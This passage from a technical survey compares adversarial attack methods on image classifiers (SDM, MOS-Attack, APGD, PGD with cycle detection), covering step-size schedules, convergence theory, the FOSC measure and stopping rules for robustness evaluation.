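Liu and colleagues developed SDM, short for Sequential Difference Maximization, after finding that high cross-entropy often came without a misclassification. It divides the attack into stages, each starting from the image that the previous stage produced. The first stage maximises −p_y, so under an ℓ∞ limit it is PGD on CE once again. Stage n, for n from 2 to 5, uses a ratio that they call the DPDR loss. While the classifier is still right, the ratio is

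DPDR = (p_r − p_y) / (p_r − p₍ₙ₎ + 10⁻¹⁰)

where p₍ₙ₎ is the nth-largest probability. In stage 2, the strongest rival is itself the second-largest class, so the denominator is just the tiny constant and the attack follows the probability margin. From stage 3 on, the denominator rewards a wider gap between the rival and the nth class.

For the cat photograph, the stage 3 loss is (0.175 − 0.786)/(0.175 − 0.039) = −4.5. If 0.02 of probability moves from truck to dog, the loss rises to −3.4, although cat's probability hasn't changed. After the crossing, the loss uses a different denominator so that lowering the nth class's probability still raises the loss.

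A 100-step attack has two cycles of five stages, with ten steps per stage. The table shows the attack success rates that Liu and colleagues measured on ResNet-34 networks at ε = 8/255, averaged over four kinds of adversarial training. SDM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack each ran for 500 steps, and APGD had ten runs of 50 steps.

| Data set | PGD | APGD | Carlini and Wagner's attack | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
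| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 50.1% | 52.5% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% | 77.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 74.7% | 75.7% | 77.7% | 80.2% |

The paper emphasises SDM's lead of more than 4 points over APGD. It doesn't say which loss APGD used, but APGD's results are so close to PGD's with CE that it probably used CE too. In that case, much of the lead comes from comparing a good loss with a poor one. SDM's lead over Carlini and Wagner's attack is 1.5 to 2.6 points. At larger limits, SDM's lead can disappear. At 16/255 on one CIFAR-10 network, APGD succeeded on 92.93% of images and SDM on 92.63%, although the paper says SDM was strongest at every limit.

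SDM is more impressive with few steps. On the ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training, ten steps of SDM succeeded on 56.87% of CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than PGD on CE did with 500 steps. The team had chosen the schedule using this network among others, and the schedule matters with only ten steps. Five stages of two steps beat two stages of five by an average of 3.4 points, whereas the schedules they tried with 50 steps differed by less than 0.1 points.

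An SDM step takes on average less than 10% longer than a PGD step. SDM's success rate was on average 0.25 percentage points lower than that of the full AutoAttack, but SDM used 15% to 20% as much computation.

### Using all the losses at once

The methods so far use their losses in sequence, whereas *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) optimises eight together: CE, the margin loss, DLR, a variant of CE and four formulas that earlier researchers had found by automated search. The attack keeps a small set of changed copies of the image. For each loss, it takes the best value that any copy achieves, then raises the lowest of these eight values, using smooth versions of "maximum" and "minimum". One copy can therefore do well on some losses while another does well on the rest.

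With five copies, the attack's success rate differed by at most 0.2 points from that of eight separate APGD runs, one per loss, on all 17 models. A single copy came close too, probably because the losses rarely conflict. Guo and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, 61% of the copies that mattered scored well on all eight losses at once.

A version with three of the automatically found losses matched the version with all eight. A version with CE, the margin loss and DLR did no better than APGD on CE alone on most of the models tested. Similarly, Antoniou and colleagues found that maximising a weighted sum of CE and the margin loss at every step was weaker, on all 15 CIFAR-10 models, than using one loss after the other.

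### Which remedy for which budget

Several of these teams attacked the same public network, a WideResNet-28-10 with 92.44% accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images, so their results can be compared.

| Attack | Most steps per image | Robust accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on CE | 100 | 70.28% | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
| APGD on DLR | 100 | 68.23% | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
| Alternating losses | 100 | 67.46% | Xie and colleagues |
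| Variant A+ | 100 | 67.44% | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
| PMA | 100 | 67.33% | Xie and colleagues |
| Eight losses, five copies | 250 | 67.51% | Guo and colleagues |
| APGD on targeted DLR | 900 | 67.29% | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
| PMA, then targeted DLR | 1,000 | 67.20% | Xie and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | 4,900 | 67.31% | Xie and colleagues |

With about ten steps per image, such as when checking a model during training, the strongest evidence favors SDM. With a hundred steps, PMA and variant A+ are nearly tied, and they also differ by at most 0.11 points on the three other networks that both teams attacked. PMA works best as one long run, since dividing its hundred steps among five restarts raised robust accuracy by about 0.3 points.

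With around a thousand steps, PMA followed by targeted runs is the best choice. On all 29 of Xie's models, it reduced robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did, by 0.02 to 0.15 percentage points, in a quarter of the time. If the logits are very large, the evaluator should either rescale them before using any method that starts from cross-entropy (CE) or probabilities, or go straight to targeted runs with the DLR loss.

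## Choosing step sizes and what is known about convergence

The loss determines which direction an attack moves in, but the attacker still has to choose the step size. If the steps are too small, the attack never reaches the edge of the allowed set, and if they are too large, it jumps back and forth over the optimum. The usual solution is to start with large steps and shrink them. Theorems support this approach, but under assumptions that real classifiers rarely meet.

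### What it means for an attack to converge

An attack can converge in three senses. The image may stop changing between steps, the loss may stop rising, or the outcome may become final, so that more steps would not move the image across the decision boundary. Evaluators care about the outcome but usually monitor the loss, because they get a new value at every step.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compared the loss with the attack's outcome on small classifiers for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images of clothing. The study recorded all 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 images per model. The adversarially trained models had similar average loss curves but substantially different robust accuracies. The models differed more clearly in the number of steps before the first misclassification.

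Durgule also took the flattening of the loss as a sign that 20 steps were enough. This inference is risky because when Croce and Hein ran PGD with fixed step sizes for 1,000 steps, the loss levelled off early, below the values that an attack with adjustable step sizes reached on the same models.

### Steps that are too large or too small

Suppose an attack adjusts a single input value x to maximise −(x − 0.3)², which peaks at x = 0.3. It starts at 0 and moves by 0.25 at each step in the direction of the gradient's sign. The first step goes to 0.25 and the second to 0.5. The gradient is now negative, so the third step returns to 0.25, and the attack alternates between 0.25 and 0.5 forever.

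The loss also alternates, between −0.0025 and −0.04, so the result depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. An attack should therefore keep the best image it has found. But if the classifier is wrong only for x between 0.27 and 0.33, even the best image, at x = 0.25, fails. Halving the step to 0.125 and starting again from 0.25 leads to 0.375, which also fails. Halving the step again, to 0.0625, leads to 0.3125, where the classifier is wrong and the attack succeeds.

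*On Faster Convergence of Scaled Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with two inputs, in which the search jumps between opposite corners of a small square around the best point. The paper proposes multiplying the sign step by the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so that steps shrink as the gradient does. In the example above, with the same factor of 0.25, each step would then halve the distance to 0.3. But this works badly for a cross-entropy attack, because a confident classifier's gradient is tiny at the start and the attack would hardly move.

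Oscillation affects only the pixels whose best value lies inside the permitted range. If the loss keeps rising all the way to a pixel's limit, the projection returns the pixel to that limit after every step. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack when the whole image falls into a repeating cycle, because further steps would be wasted.

If the steps are too small, an attack can run out of iterations before it reaches the perturbation limit. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, found PGD weaker than the one-step FGSM and attributes this to PGD's step size of 0.01. Ten such steps can move an input by at most 0.1, while FGSM moves it by the full limit, which was as high as 0.3. PGD overtook FGSM once the step size reached about 0.05. The paper describes the problem as specific to normalised tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to pixels.

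Its recommended step size, ε divided by the number of steps, is the smallest that can reach the edge of the permitted range, and it does so only if the attack starts at the original image and the gradient's sign never changes. From a random start, a pixel may have to cross the whole range, a distance of 2ε. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, point out that 12 steps of ε/6 are enough to cross this distance, and that training with more steps of this size added little or no robustness. As a rule of thumb, the number of steps times the step size should be at least 2ε. With ε = 8/255 and ten steps, the step size should be at least 1.6/255.

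An attacker can also shrink the step size on a schedule set in advance. Antoniou and colleagues describe two common schedules. One divides the step size by ten at two points during the run. The other lowers it from 2ε to 0 along a cosine curve, so that it is ε at the halfway point and about 0.05ε after 90% of the steps. Neither schedule adjusts to how well the attack is doing.

### How APGD adjusts its steps

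APGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, shrinks its step size only when progress stalls. The user chooses the number of steps, and everything else is fixed:

1. The first step has size 2ε, enough to carry any pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other.
2. Each later step mixes an ordinary PGD step with the previous move.
3. At certain checkpoints, APGD tests whether the search is still progressing.
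4. If it isn't, APGD halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

With u for the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach and η for the current step size, the update under an ℓ∞ limit is

u = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

next x = Π( xₖ + 0.75·(u − xₖ) + 0.25·(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

The last term is the momentum. It carries over a quarter of the previous move, which damps the swings that large early steps cause.

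APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds. The first is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. The second is that APGD didn't halve the step size at the previous checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since then. The second condition catches cycles in which most steps raise the loss but none exceeds the best loss already found.

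The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later gap is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, but never shorter than 6. For 100 steps, the gaps are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, which puts the checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The check at step 99 comes after the last gradient step, so at most seven halvings can affect the search. Seven halvings reduce the initial step of 2ε to ε/64, which is an eighth of a pixel level at ε = 8/255.

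The table runs the first six steps of APGD on the one-dimensional example, with ε = 0.5, next to the fixed step of 0.25.

| Step | x, fixed step | Loss | x, APGD | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.090 | 0 | −0.090 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.003 | 0.5 | −0.040 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.040 | −0.125 | −0.181 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.003 | 0.188 | −0.013 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.040 | 0.5 | −0.040 |
| 5 | 0.25 | −0.003 | −0.172 | −0.223 |
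| 6 | 0.5 | −0.040 | 0.164 | −0.018 |

APGD does worse at first. It swings across the whole range and soon repeats a cycle of three points. By step 22, only 8 of its steps have raised the loss, and it needed 17 to keep its step size. So it goes back to 0.188, its best point, and continues with steps of 0.5 instead of 1. If every later checkpoint also halves the step, the final steps are smaller than 0.01, while the fixed-step attack is still jumping between 0.25 and 0.5.

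### How APGD compared with fixed steps

Croce and Hein first tested APGD on robust networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using 1,000 test images. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, and ran APGD with budgets from 25 to 1,000 steps. At every budget, APGD reached a higher average cross-entropy than PGD did with any of the fixed step sizes, and it almost always reduced robust accuracy further. With a larger budget, APGD's loss rose more slowly but ended higher, because it took large steps for longer.

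The comparison of losses on 43 models included six fixed-step attacks, which used three step sizes with and without momentum. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, on 37 with the margin loss and on 35 with DLR. This is a demanding test because the best of the six differed from model to model, so an evaluator would have to run them all to find it. On average, though, a fixed step of ε/4 with momentum came within two points of APGD, so ε/4 is a reasonable choice for anyone who must use plain PGD.

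APGD did worse than fixed-step attacks mainly on models where a step of 2ε worked best. A step that large keeps moving pixels from one end of their allowed range to the other, and Croce and Hein compare it to an informed random search. They suspect that these defences distort the loss so badly that following its gradient closely doesn't help. If the 2ε step works best on a model, that is therefore a reason to distrust the model's gradients.

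The conjugate-gradient attack of Yamamura and colleagues uses APGD's step-size rule. Conjugate-gradient methods usually choose each step size by trying several, but every trial needs another pass through the network, so APGD's rule requires less computation.

### A kink that no step size gets past

Shrinking the steps stops oscillation around a smooth peak, but it doesn't always help where the loss has a kink, an abrupt change in slope. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives a two-dimensional problem on which sign steps fail under every possible step-size schedule. The function is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so it has no false minimum to get stuck in.

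It can be rewritten as a targeted attack on the margin loss. Take an image with two pixels, 0.6 and 0.4, and a limit of ε = 0.3. The logits are

- cat, the true class: 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂
- dog: −0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂
- truck, the target: 0.45

The cat logit starts at 0.7 and the dog logit at 0.3. The attack minimises the larger of these two logits minus the truck logit. While cat is ahead, a sign step lowers the first pixel and raises the second by the same amount. Once dog is ahead, the next step does the opposite. The two pixels therefore always add up to 1, and so do the cat and dog logits. The larger of these logits can't fall below 0.5, so the truck logit, at 0.45, is never the highest.

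An attack that uses cross-entropy for the target can still make the classifier predict truck, because this loss depends on both rival classes and steps that reduce it lower both pixels. Three steps of 0.1 bring the pixels to 0.3 and 0.1, where cat has 0.4, dog has 0 and the classifier predicts truck. Steps along the margin loss's full gradient would also make progress, since they lower one pixel by more than they raise the other, but using only the gradient's sign discards that difference.

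Such kinks appear in the margin loss wherever two rivals tie. An untargeted attack maximises the largest rival's lead, so it moves away from a tie, as in the V-shaped example of Gowal and colleagues. A targeted attack minimises the largest rival's lead over the target, and the best point often lies exactly on a tie, which sign steps keep jumping across. This may partly explain why Andriushchenko and colleagues found the margin loss slow in targeted attacks.

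Losses that compare only the target class with the true class, as BETA does, do not have this kind of kink. But many networks use ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs, which put kinks in the logits themselves. No choice of loss removes those.

### Convergence theorems and their assumptions

In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved what they describe as the first convergence result for gradient attacks on a neural network. With high probability, an attack with a small enough step size η gets within a distance of order √η of a local maximum, in a number of steps of order 1/η². Halving the guaranteed distance therefore requires a quarter of the step size and 16 times as many steps. If the step size shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate, the attack converges to the local maximum itself.

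The proof shows that the gradient doesn't vanish inside the allowed ball, so the attack soon reaches the surface, where no saddle point traps it. This fits the common observation that attacks end at the surface after few steps. But the theorem applies only to a two-layer network with smooth units and random, untrained weights, attacked using true gradients of a squared loss under a small ℓ2 limit. The network's width must also grow as the number of inputs to the power 2.5, which is about 500 million units for a CIFAR-10 image, before any constant factor. The theorem is evidence about networks at the start of training, and we can infer little from it about trained, robust ones.

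Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, note that taking the sign of the gradient is the same as dividing each entry by its absolute value. PGD is therefore gradient ascent in which each pixel has its own step size, set by the current gradient alone. That step size grows as the gradient shrinks, so it is largest near a peak, where it should be smallest. Their attack, AdaMI, instead divides by a running average over past steps.

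Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, go further and allow each pixel's scale factor only to shrink. Their theorem covers a momentum attack whose overall step size falls as 1/√t, where t counts the steps. After T steps, the loss at the average of all the images visited is within order 1/√T of the maximum, so taking four times as many steps halves the bound. AdaMI has a similar guarantee. Both theorems require bounded gradients and momentum that fades over time.

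The theorems also require the loss to be concave (hill-shaped) over the whole allowed set. Both papers defend this by pointing out that the set is small and that a successful attack raises the loss, but a convex (bowl-shaped) loss can also rise. For a linear classifier, both cross-entropy and the margin loss are convex functions of the pixels, so the theorems don't cover even logistic regression, where a single FGSM step finds the best possible change. None of these results covers APGD either.

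The 2026 paper's experiments don't test the theorem directly, because they use constant overall step sizes and the algorithm returns the last image instead of the average. The paper's main evidence of instability is that adversarial examples made on one network fooled another 37.1% of the time after two steps of a sign attack, but only 15.5% after 20. On the network the examples were made on, the same method succeeded on 99.7% of images. The drop therefore probably shows that longer attacks fit that network's peculiarities more closely, and it is weak evidence that they fail to converge on that network. For white-box evaluation, the argument for shrinking steps rests mostly on APGD's results.

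### Measuring convergence with FOSC

The size of the gradient is a poor test of convergence, because at the edge of the allowed set the gradient can be large while the attack has nowhere left to go. Wang and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the limit into account, the first-order stationary condition or FOSC. With g for the gradient of the loss at the current image xₖ, it is

FOSC = max ⟨x − xₖ, g⟩ over all allowed images x

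The angle brackets mean that matching entries are multiplied and the products added. FOSC is the most that any allowed move could raise the loss if the gradient stayed constant. It is never negative, because not moving is allowed and gives 0.

For an ℓ∞ limit, the maximum has a closed form. Writing x₀ for the original image, split the move x − xₖ into (x − x₀) + (x₀ − xₖ). Only the first part depends on x. Each of its entries may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, and the best choice is ε with the sign of the matching entry of g. That contributes ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, written ‖g‖₁, so

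FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨xₖ − x₀, g⟩

It equals 0 when the gradient is zero, or when every pixel with a nonzero gradient is already at its limit in the gradient's direction.

The two-pixel image from the first PGD example started at 120 and 4, with ε = 8/255. After one step it was at 125 and 0, where the gradient of cross-entropy is (2.94, −1.96). The first term of FOSC is 8/255 × (2.94 + 1.96) = 0.154, and the second is (5 × 2.94 + 4 × 1.96)/255 = 0.088. FOSC is the difference, 0.065.

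The closed form assumes that the second pixel could still fall by four levels, but that pixel is already at 0. The safe calculation multiplies each gradient entry's absolute value by the room its pixel has left, and adds up the results.

| | Pixel values | FOSC, closed form | FOSC, with the pixel range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120, 4 | 0.140 | 0.112 |
| After step 1 | 125, 0 | 0.065 | 0.035 |
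| After step 2 | 128, 0 | 0.032 | 0 |

The attack has converged after the second step, but the closed form doesn't reflect this. The difference could be large on images with many black or white pixels, such as handwritten digits.

Wang and colleagues sorted attacked CIFAR-10 images into 20 groups by FOSC. The groups with lower FOSC had lower accuracy and higher loss. They also tracked 20 individual images, and FOSC fell towards 0 on all of them, while the loss levelled off at very different values. FOSC is easier to interpret than the loss because its target is always 0. However, it still depends on the scale of the gradient, so its values may not be comparable between models. Dividing it by ε‖g‖₁ would remove that dependence.

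A high FOSC after the last step means the attack has not converged. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, used FOSC to find networks whose robustness had been overestimated. They trained CIFAR-100 networks with identical settings and different random seeds. In an ordinary run, robust accuracy was 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while in an unstable run it was 28.7% and 10.4%. FOSC rose sharply in the epoch when the instability began, but accuracy under PGD fluctuated only slightly.

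A low FOSC is much weaker evidence. If cross-entropy's gradient has rounded to zero, FOSC is 0 before the attack has moved. FOSC can also be 0 when the gradient is accurate. Robey and colleagues' three-class example limits the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, so the matching FOSC uses the gradient's ℓ2 length instead of ‖g‖₁. It is 0 at the allowed image with the highest cross-entropy, which the classifier labels correctly even though another allowed image crosses the decision boundary.

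With the margin loss, FOSC can still be 0 when the attack has missed an adversarial example. In Gowal and colleagues' V-shaped example, the right-hand end is a local maximum with a margin loss of −0.1 and a slope of 0.4. The input has moved by its full limit of 1, so FOSC is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, but the classifier is wrong at the left-hand end. FOSC can also jump when the highest-scoring wrong class changes. It is about 0.4 just to the right of the V's lowest point and about 0.7 just to the left, where a different class sets the slope.

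When an attack fails with FOSC near 0 and a gradient that hasn't vanished, more steps of the same kind are unlikely to help. Trying a new starting point, another target class or a different loss is a better use of the remaining computation.

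## When to stop a fixed-budget attack

A fixed-budget attack has done its job on an image once it finds a single crossing inside the limit. On images where it finds none, the attacker has to decide how long to keep looking. After each step, a program can apply these rules in order:

1. If the classifier gets the current image wrong, save the image and stop.
2. If the run has already visited exactly this image, end the run.
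3. If the loss has stopped improving, shrink the steps or end the run.
4. If the run has reached its step limit, end it.
5. After a failed run, start another one if the budget allows. Otherwise, record that the attack found nothing.

An image that crosses the decision boundary proves that an adversarial example exists, and a repeated image can prove that the run will never find one. Stopping at a plateau or a step limit saves computation but proves neither.

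### Checking for a crossing at every step

Checking for success during the run takes almost no extra compute, because the forward pass needed for the gradient also gives the logits of the current image. Only the last image needs an extra pass. But Doldo and colleagues found that PGD in three popular attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, didn't check, so every image went through all the steps.

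The stopping check should compare the predicted class with the true label, or with the target in a targeted attack. A cross-entropy threshold can't replace this comparison, because with more than two classes the decision boundary doesn't correspond to a single cross-entropy value.

The program also has to save the successful image, because later steps can undo the success. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) call it a silent success when a run produces an adversarial example but ends on an image that the classifier gets right. They found that PGD in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks always returned the last image. They fix this with a wrapper around the attack that saves the best image so far.

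An attack that returns its best image must prefer a misclassified image to a correctly classified one, even if the misclassified image has a lower loss. In Robey and colleagues' three-class example, suppose a random start lands on (0.5, −0.4). The classifier is already wrong there, with class 3 ahead by 0.1, and CE is 0.921. PGD on CE then moves to (0, −0.2), where CE is 0.970 and the classifier is right. This is both the last image and the one with the highest loss, so the attack fails if it uses either rule to choose what to return.

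APGD, as Croce and Hein published it, returns the image with the highest loss. This is safe with the margin loss or DLR, which are positive only when the classifier is wrong, but with CE it can return a correctly classified image even after the attack has found a misclassified one.

### Rounding and random models

An attack that stops right after the image crosses the decision boundary leaves it close to the boundary, where rounding to whole pixel levels can move it back across. On the two-pixel image from the first PGD example, the values 127.1 and 0.6 give a margin of −0.001, so the classifier is wrong. Rounding the values to 127 and 1 raises the margin to 0.007, which makes the classifier right again.

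*Walking on the Edge* (2019) measured attack success rates with and without rounding. Rounding barely affected attacks that changed images a lot, but it lowered the success rates of attacks that stopped near the boundary.

Rounding is safest inside the loop. *PGD-Imp* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) rounds a copy of the image after each step, tests the copy, and continues from the unrounded image if the test fails. Continuing from the rounded copy would erase any step smaller than half a level. On an undefended ResNet-50 with a limit of two levels, plain PGD with 100 steps changed the images by an average ℓ2 length of 2.44. With the stopping rule, the attack needed 9.9 steps on average and the length fell to 1.60. Both versions succeeded on every image. The paper's printed algorithm has the untargeted test backwards because it stops when the prediction equals the true label, but the success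 rates suggest that the code had it right.

An ℓ∞ attack doesn't need rounding if it starts from the original image and both ε and the step size are whole numbers of levels, because every image it produces is then already in whole levels. A random start or a step of 1.6/255 produces fractional levels. Some CIFAR-10 evaluations use ε = 0.031, which is 7.9 levels, so a pixel changed by the full ε rounds to a change of 8 levels and exceeds the limit. The program should round such values towards the original image.

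Randomised models need a stricter test, because one wrong label may be luck. If a model mislabels an unchanged image 5% of the time, an attack that checks the label 100 times without altering the image has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one error. Croce and Hein therefore classified each finished image five times. When several attacks produced candidates for the same image, they kept the one the model got wrong most often. Evaluators who do this should use fresh runs for the final count, because the selection favours candidates that the model got wrong by chance.

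### Stopping on a repeated image

It is harder to decide when to stop on images that never cross the decision boundary. Doldo and colleagues noticed that PGD under an ℓ∞ limit often cycles on such images, and that the attack can safely stop as soon as it returns to a perturbed image it has already visited.

The proof is short. Let F(x) be the image that one PGD step produces from x. If the step size is fixed, the gradient is deterministic and there is no momentum, F depends only on x. Now suppose that the image at step j is identical to the image at an earlier step i. Then

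xⱼ₊₁ = F(xⱼ) = F(xᵢ) = xᵢ₊₁

and by the same argument xⱼ₊₂ = xᵢ₊₂, and so on. Every later image is a copy of one between steps i and j − 1. The classifier got all of those right, or the run would have stopped already, so no number of further steps can produce a crossing.

The two-pixel image shows the simplest case if ε is reduced to 6/255. The first step moves the pixels from 120 and 4 to 125 and 0. The second raises the first pixel to its new limit of 126, and the third changes neither pixel. The run can stop there, with a margin of 0.015.

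The proof needs all of its conditions. With momentum, the next image depends on the last two images, so one repeated image doesn't guarantee a repeated path. APGD also changes its step size, so the same image can lead to a different next image. A randomised model can give a different gradient on each visit. Even on an ordinary model, small differences in GPU arithmetic between runs can flip the sign of a gradient entry close to zero. The proof doesn't depend on the choice of loss, so it holds for the margin loss or a targeted loss as well as for CE.

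Storing and comparing every image would be slow, so the program multiplies each perturbation by a fixed random vector and compares the resulting numbers. Two different images should rarely produce the same number by chance, but a thousand steps give about 500,000 pairs to compare, and a false match would end a run that might still have succeeded. Taking one more step and checking that the next numbers also match would almost eliminate this risk.

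### What the early exits save

Doldo and colleagues attacked 12 defended models from RobustBench with up to 1,000 steps of PGD on CE. Successful attacks took a median of three steps on 11 of the models and two on the twelfth. Nearly all the computation therefore goes to images that survive. On the 2019 CIFAR-10 network in the table below, these images account for 99.8% of the steps even when the attack stops as soon as an image is misclassified.

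The table gives the total steps, in millions, for four of the models. The first column of figures counts 1,000 steps for each image that the model labels correctly.

| Model | No early exit | Stop on a crossing | Stop on a crossing or a repeated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 38.7 | 29.1 | 2.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 from 2019, CIFAR-10 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
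| Adaptive smoothing model, CIFAR-100 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Compared with stopping on crossings alone, cycle detection saved about 90% or more of the steps on eight models, 42% and 46% on two, and less than 2% on the last two. On the first eight, half of the surviving images repeated within 33 to 88 steps, depending on the model. On the last two, both from the same paper on adaptive smoothing, most surviving images ran all 1,000 steps without repeating.

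A run that moves in whole levels can visit only finitely many images, so it must eventually repeat one, but with 3,072 pixel values that could take impractically long. If no repeat comes, the attack has wasted little time, because the bookkeeping made it at most about 2% slower.

### An exact stop can preserve a wrong answer

Cycle detection gives the same robust accuracy as the full PGD run, so its result is only as reliable as that run. Doldo and colleagues argue that the full run is very good and that PGD with a fixed step is often stronger than APGD. They compared the two on seven CIFAR models, using CE loss and at most 500 steps per image. APGD split these steps into five runs of 100, while PGD either stopped at the first repeat or restarted from a new random point.

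| Data set and clean accuracy | APGD | PGD, one run | PGD, restart after each repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 85.21% | 56.48% | 45.02% | 45.03% |
| CIFAR-100, 80.18% | 51.01% | 40.30% | 40.33% |
| CIFAR-100, 75.22% | 48.41% | 48.19% | 47.85% |
| CIFAR-100, 70.76% | 38.46% | 38.93% | 38.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 91.73% | 70.09% | 59.05% | 58.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 89.69% | 69.35% | 62.02% | 61.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 83.53% | 58.38% | 59.61% | 59.34% |

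PGD beats APGD on five of the seven models, by 7 to 11 points on four of them. But at least one of these large gaps is probably an error. In 2020, Croce and Hein attacked the CIFAR-10 model with 89.69% clean accuracy, also using CE and five APGD runs of 100 steps, and measured 61.47% robust accuracy. The newer test measured 69.35% with APGD on the same model, which suggests that something went wrong in that test, and the other three large gaps may have the same cause. The remaining three models give no evidence that a fixed step is stronger, since APGD was 1.23 and 0.47 points better on two of them and 0.22 points worse on the third.

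The bigger problem is the loss. Doldo and colleagues left out DLR because they had seen only marginal differences between it and CE, but the difference is large on the CIFAR-100 model with 75.22% clean accuracy, a network from 2023. When Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked the same model, APGD with CE did about as well as PGD, while targeted DLR lowered robust accuracy to 42.70%.

On this model, PGD with cycle detection stopped early on at least 549 of the 10,000 test images without finding an adversarial example that exists within the limit. These are more than one in nine of the images that survived the attack. Stopping early was correct each time, in that more steps of the same attack would have been wasted.

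Cycle detection is still a very good first pass. On this model, it processed all 7,522 correctly labelled images in about 184,000 steps, or roughly 25 per image. An evaluator can use the time saved to try a better loss on the images that the first pass did not fool.

### Plateaus and step limits

Attacks with momentum or changing step sizes need another stopping rule, and they usually stop when the loss no longer improves. *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical rule for an attack that alters a photograph so that a face-recognition network matches it to a different person. The attack stops when each of the last five changes in the loss is at most 0.0001, when two of the last five steps failed to improve the loss, or after 1,000 steps.

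Stopping when the loss changes by less than a fixed threshold, such as 0.0001, suits a loss that is a distance between 0 and 1, but it can end a run too early with cross-entropy (CE). Suppose a two-class model starts with a margin of 12, and each step lowers it by 0.5. After five steps the margin is 9.5, but CE has risen only from 0.000006 to 0.000075. Every change is below the threshold, so the run ends, although another 20 steps at the same pace would have crossed the decision boundary. Monitoring the margin instead avoids this.

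The rule about two failed steps is also too strict for APGD, whose large early steps often lower the loss. It would end most runs before the step size first shrinks.

Pintor and colleagues instead use a relative threshold to check for convergence after the run has finished. They track the best loss so far and divide its improvement over the last ten steps by its improvement over the whole run. If the ratio is 1% or more, the attack hadn't converged. For example, if the best CE rose from 0.25 to 1.05 and 0.02 of that increase came in the last ten steps, the ratio is 2.5% and the run was too short. The ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the loss. If the gradient is zero everywhere, the loss never changes and the ratio is 0 divided by 0, so they test for zero gradients first.

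The step limit is the crudest stopping rule, and setting it too low makes a model look more robust than it is. Pintor and colleagues cite two published defences whose evaluations used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. Raising a limit that is already high achieves little. Doldo and colleagues ran PGD with cycle detection on the seven CIFAR models with limits of 500 and 1,000 steps. Doubling the limit lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.09 points, and not at all on four models. Changing the loss lowered it by more than 4 points on one of those four.

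### Restarts under a fixed budget

A new run from a random starting point can raise the attack's success rate but not lower it, as long as the program counts an image as broken if any run succeeds. The new run is needed only on the images that have survived so far. Even so, another start may not be the best use of the remaining steps.

In the comparison above, restarting after each repeat lowered robust accuracy by 0.10 to 0.34 points on five of the seven models. On four of those five, restarting took 11 to 14 times as many steps on surviving images. Robust accuracy rose on the other two models, by one image in 10,000 on one and three in 10,000 on the other. That shouldn't happen if both versions begin with the same run, so either the starting points differed or the arithmetic wasn't fully repeatable.

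For the CIFAR-100 model with 75.22% clean accuracy, restarts gained 0.34 points over a single PGD run. Al-Najjar and Jelasity found that one 100-step run of APGD with DLR gained 4.27 points over that PGD run. So after a failed run, it usually makes sense to change the loss or the target class before changing the starting point.

A simple attack can be competitive if it is restarted many times. Croce and Hein mention one defence whose developers had measured 52.81% robust accuracy using a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or up to 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack reached 52.84%. This defence was the only model in Croce and Hein's main comparison on which AutoAttack didn't improve on the published figure.

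### Cheaper steps instead of fewer

An attacker with very little computing time may have to stop runs before they converge. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, propose reducing the computation in each step instead. They observed that after the first few steps of PGD, the values inside the network hardly change from one step to the next. Their attack, Spiking-PGD, reuses a layer's old output when the relative change in the layer's input since the previous step is below a threshold. Reuse would normally block the gradient at that layer, so the attack substitutes an approximate gradient.

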